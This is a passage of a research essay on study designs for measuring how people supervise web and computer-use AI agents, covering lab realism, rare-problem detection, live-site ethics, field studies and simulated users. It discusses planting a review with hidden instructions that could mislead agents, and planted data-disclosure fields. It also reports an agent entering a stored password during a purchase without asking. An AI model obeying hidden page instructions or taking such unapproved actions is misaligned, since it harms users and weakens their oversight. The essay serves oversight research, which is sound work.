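Even people using their own accounts may have been less careful than at home. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, a blog post about the experiment, Andrew Patrick argues that taking part in research changes how people behave, and that the results therefore overestimate how often people ignore such warnings in real life. A participant might reasonably think that a university wouldn't let a criminal steal their password during its own study. But everyone had already seen two signs of an attack before the warning page, which may have made them more suspicious.

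A later study, *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies* (Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2011), supports Patrick's concern. It repeated a different experiment on browser warnings. Participants acted very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life, and they attributed the difference to the safety of the laboratory. Some may have been making excuses, since admitting to ignoring a warning is embarrassing. The study also didn't compare role-play with real accounts, so it doesn't show how much using one or the other changes behaviour.

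Researchers could run the same test with a web agent by randomly assigning participants to use their own details or invented ones on the same loan form. Software on the laptop would stop the details from reaching the lender. If participants let the agent disclose an invented number 50% of the time and their own number 35% of the time, the study would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most studies of supervision recruit far fewer people, so an ordinary study can't also test the effect of stakes.

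### When problems are rare

Planting a problem in most episodes gives researchers enough of them to analyze, but research on visual search suggests that this alone could make participants much better at noticing them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

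In later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's group found that most of this effect came from people needing more evidence before they reported a target. They could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer. This suggests that people had become used to pressing the "no" key and sometimes noticed the target a moment too late. A person who has clicked "approve" two hundred times might also notice a problem too late, but they can't take back the click if the agent has already sent the form.

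Searching a picture for a few seconds is quite different from following an agent for ten minutes, so the 30% figure doesn't carry over to web agents. People probably still shift their threshold when watching an agent, because they have good reason to interrupt less when interrupting is rarely the right choice.

The signal detection model described earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose a study has 100 single-decision episodes, 60 of which contain a problem. Participants stop 70% of the problems and interrupt 10% of the acceptable episodes, which gives a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.8. Suppose also that one in a thousand episodes at home has a problem. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 episodes at home if people's sensitivity stayed the same and only their threshold changed.

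| Setting | Problems caught | Acceptable episodes interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 42 of 60 (70%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Home, same threshold | 70 of 100 (70%) | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) |
| Home, higher threshold | 30 of 100 (30%) | 999 of 99,900 (1%) |
| Home, much higher threshold | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 99,900 (0.1%) |

In the study, 42 of 46 interventions are justified. If people kept the same threshold for intervening at home, only 70 of about 10,000 interventions would be justified, and few people would tolerate so many false alarms for long. They might then catch 30% of problems or 10%, and the study can't show which. Boredom could also lower their sensitivity and make the results worse still.

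A direct measurement would be very expensive because observing 30 problems at a rate of one per thousand episodes would take 30,000 episodes, or 5,000 people doing six tasks each. A cheaper compromise is to give each participant five tasks without a planted problem and then one with a problem. Every planted problem is then a surprise, although five episodes without a problem build much less confidence than months of use. With 48 participants and four strategies, this design yields only 12 planted problems per strategy, so it needs more people than a design with a planted problem in every task.

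Rarity may also change which strategy looks best. Watching for mistakes depends on staying alert, so rarity should weaken it more than a strategy in which software prompts the user with a specific question at the risky moment. Chen and colleagues found that agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies. If that benefit comes from how the agent works when it has a plan, it may last better at home than people's success at catching mistakes. If it comes from people correcting bad plans, it could fade as reading plans becomes routine.

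### What ethics permits on live sites

Purchases and submissions on live sites have real consequences, so studies usually stop the agent before either one, and the researchers judge what would have happened. This leaves out everything people do afterwards, such as noticing a wrong date in the confirmation email and cancelling in time. Participants who know that the agent will stop also have little reason to watch the payment page, so researchers can leave the stopping point unannounced and have software intercept the final click. They can also make small losses real by giving each participant $30 to spend through the agent and letting them keep whatever is left, although losing a few dollars of study money is much less serious than losing savings.

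Sellers and other users of the websites haven't agreed to take part in the study. If 48 people each request six loan quotes with invented details, lenders receive 288 false inquiries and may have staff call the applicants. Booking a hotel room can keep it from another guest, and a test message or review reaches real readers. Researchers who want to avoid this harm choose tasks that only involve reading, or stop the agent before it submits anything. Either choice shifts the study towards actions with low stakes.

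A site's terms may also forbid automated visitors or false information. Getting the owner's permission solves this, but the owner may then exempt the study from bot checks or look after the site more carefully than usual, so participants don't see quite the same site as other people.

Planting an attack on a public page would be worse, because a review with hidden instructions could mislead other people's agents. Schechter and colleagues show how to avoid this. Their fake warnings came from a proxy, a program on the study laptop that rewrote the bank's pages before they reached the browser, so the bank's own site was unchanged. The proxy always used a secure connection to the bank, even when it made the connection appear insecure to the browser.

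Researchers can plant the optional Social Security field in the same way and block the number, as described earlier. Planting an attack measures how people react when one reaches them, but not how often attacks would reach them. For example, a real shop might delete a malicious review within an hour, while the planted one appears every time.

Schechter and colleagues also allowed deception only if it made participants believe they were less secure than they really were. The planted field satisfies this rule because participants think the number was sent when it wasn't. Telling participants that the number stays on the laptop while sending it to the lender would break the rule. Researchers who want to use real personal data to study how people respond to false reassurance therefore have to block the data from being sent.

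Telling participants that the study is about catching an agent's mistakes would make them look for mistakes. The consent form in the banking study said that the researchers would observe people's actions, but not that they were interested in passwords. At the end, the researchers explained the purpose, the fake signs of attack and the precautions, and told participants how to protect themselves from real attacks. Such debriefing is necessary, but the same people can't take part in a follow-up because they would expect an attack. On a small campus, they may also warn their friends.

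Privacy limits what researchers can record. The banking participants sat alone in a room where nobody could see the screen, and the proxy logged whether they submitted a password but not the password itself. They reported whether the number of pennies in their balance was odd or even, rather than the balance itself. These precautions were sensible, but they prevented the researchers from finding out what the three people with conflicting records had done. A screen recording would have shown this, but it would also have captured their bank account information.

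Some people will refuse to take part however careful the researchers are. Three people declined to sign the banking study's consent form because they were concerned about their private data. Another five said they couldn't remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions, and the researchers note that some of those they excluded may have claimed this to protect their privacy. A study with real accounts is therefore most likely to miss the most cautious people, which makes its participants look more careless than the public.

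### Studies closer to ordinary use

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, had 14 people design and test an agent for a coffee chain's real website. Their tool, AgentUXlab, let participants choose what the agent would show and when it would ask for confirmation. The agent was logged in to a real account with payment details. During a purchase, it entered the account's password without asking, which one participant called "definitely not the most comfortable thing".

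An invented password on a replica site is less likely to produce a reaction like that. But participants worked by remote control on the researcher's screen, so the account and the money were probably not their own. They also had only 30 minutes with the tool, after discussing the weaknesses of a simpler agent, and they were designing an agent's behavior rather than relying on an agent. The study can show what worries people about a purchase, but not how closely they would watch a purchase made with their own money.

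Longer use at home shows what people choose not to delegate. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent that works with screen readers, which read the screen aloud. The participants installed it on their own Windows computers and used it for three weeks in programs such as Word and Excel. They gave it 1,258 commands, and it fully carried out 52.5% of them.

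Participants in this study used the agent on real files and for real needs, with no researcher in the room, and they belong to a group that most studies leave out. However, some avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. Others gave up on a type of task after repeated failures. For example, trouble with formatting in Word led them to avoid similar tasks in OneNote. The 52.5% therefore describes only the tasks that people were willing to try. Participants also chose their own tasks, so researchers can't compare how two people handled the same mistake. Kodandaram and colleagues partly made up for this by rerunning the same commands with four other models, but those runs had no user.

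The published 95% interval for the success rate, 49.8% to 55.3%, treats all 1,258 commands as independent, although they came from only eight people with their own habits and documents. If results for the same person's commands had a correlation of only 0.05, the interval would be about three times as wide, or roughly 8 points either way. Months of data from a few people are therefore much more useful for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating rates.

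The logs contained screenshots of participants' own computers, so the researchers limited what they collected, removed names and restricted access. Participants could skip any task. A similar study on the web would record more, including other people's messages and names. Participants who knew this might withhold their riskiest tasks.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gathered tasks from many more people by using cloud computers instead of personal ones. Each user sets up a cloud computer, writes a task and receives recordings of two unnamed agents attempting it on identical machines. The user then votes for the better agent and says whether each one succeeded. Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing unsuitable tasks and weak agents. The best agents completed just over half of their tasks.

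The platform had 1,058 users, which makes its tasks more varied than a list written by a research team. But 821 of them were paid workers recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and they had to submit tasks to get paid. The other 237 were members of the public, who cast 1,773 of the original votes. That is about seven each, compared with two each for the paid workers, so less than a quarter of the users supplied about half the votes. The cloud computer protects users from the agent's mistakes unless they upload something private. Most importantly, users judge recordings after the agents have finished, so the votes show which agent people prefer but not whether they would have stopped either one in time.

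Developers have data without these limits on size or realism. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for newer users.

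Experienced users may have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, a laboratory study of newcomers would describe a way of supervising that many people later abandon. But people who keep using an agent for months differ from those who give up, so the figures may not show how individuals change. They also don't show whether the interrupted actions were mistakes or how many mistakes nobody noticed. People may also supervise code differently from a hotel booking. Outside researchers depend on the company's decisions about what to count and publish.

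These four sources are most useful when combined with a controlled study. Usage data can show how often people approve actions without looking, and home use can show which tasks they delegate. Researchers can then reproduce those conditions in an experiment and plant a mistake whose outcome they know.

### Who takes part

Many participants in studies of agents work in technology or attend a university. In the AgentUXlab study, 11 of the 14 participants had technical or product jobs such as software engineer, designer or project manager. In the banking study, 61 of 67 were students. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers about supervising agents and note that most worked at well-resourced companies, where the cost of running an agent hardly affected their decisions. Someone who pays for each run may stop an agent much sooner when it makes little progress.

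Technical participants may intervene more than other people because they know more about how agents fail, or less if they are more comfortable letting software act for them. Students have less money to lose and may never have applied for a loan, so they may not notice when an agent is asked for details a lender doesn't normally need. A study of loan quotes should therefore recruit people who have recently looked for a loan.

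Online recruitment reaches a wider public, but some of the participants may not be people. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, recruited 614 Prolific workers for an experiment on learning mathematics with AI. All had approval ratings of at least 99% and at least 100 completed tasks. Only 315 passed the checks for attention and authenticity, and Kumar and colleagues think this probably reflects the growing number of automated agents on such platforms. They had planned for about 600 valid participants, so the exclusions made small effects much harder to detect.

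An automated participant could bias a study of supervision in either direction. Suppose real people catch 40% of problems and a fifth of the participants are software that the checks missed. The measured rate would be 52% if the software reads every line and catches every problem, and 32% if it approves everything to finish quickly.

Attention checks create a different problem, because they also remove real people who weren't paying attention. Inattention is part of what these studies are meant to measure, unlike in most experiments, where it is a nuisance. If 30 of 100 people are inattentive and catch 20% of problems while the other 70 catch half, the true rate is 41%. Excluding the inattentive people raises the measured rate to 50%. It is better to confirm that participants are human, for example with a short video call, and keep the inattentive ones in the analysis.

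### Simulated users

Many benchmarks for agents use language models as simulated users, which cost little and don't tire. In 2026, two teams tested how well simulated users stand in for people. Both used τ-bench, a set of tasks in which a customer asks an AI agent to do things such as change a flight booking or return a purchase.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues also scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, combining conversational behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

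Simulators made the agent's work easier by being polite and giving complete information at once. When GPT-4o was the simulator, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators were also less likely than people to complain and more likely to try another approach. This is a serious weakness for studies of supervision, which depend on how people react when an agent does something wrong.

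*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks. The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated user and chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

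Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose those tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that "always failed" would probably have succeeded in further simulated runs too. This selection effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but each of those figures is based on only three tasks.

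These errors barely show in the average. The simulated success rate across all six levels is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that simulation worked well. The success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

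Simulated users also matched some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A team that tested only with simulated users would have missed the large difference in how well the agent worked for the two groups.

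Participants in both studies played customers with invented orders, so even the human results may differ from what real customers would do. The tasks were also conversations, with no browser to watch and no pause button. Supervising an agent on a screen requires sustained attention, so the gap between simulated and real users could be larger in browser tasks.

Simulated users are still useful. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Researchers planning a supervision study can use a simulated participant to find broken buttons, confirm that a planted field appears and check whether the log records an intervention. A simulated participant that automatically approves every request can also supply the baseline described earlier. Researchers still need human participants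 to measure how often people notice the optional field.
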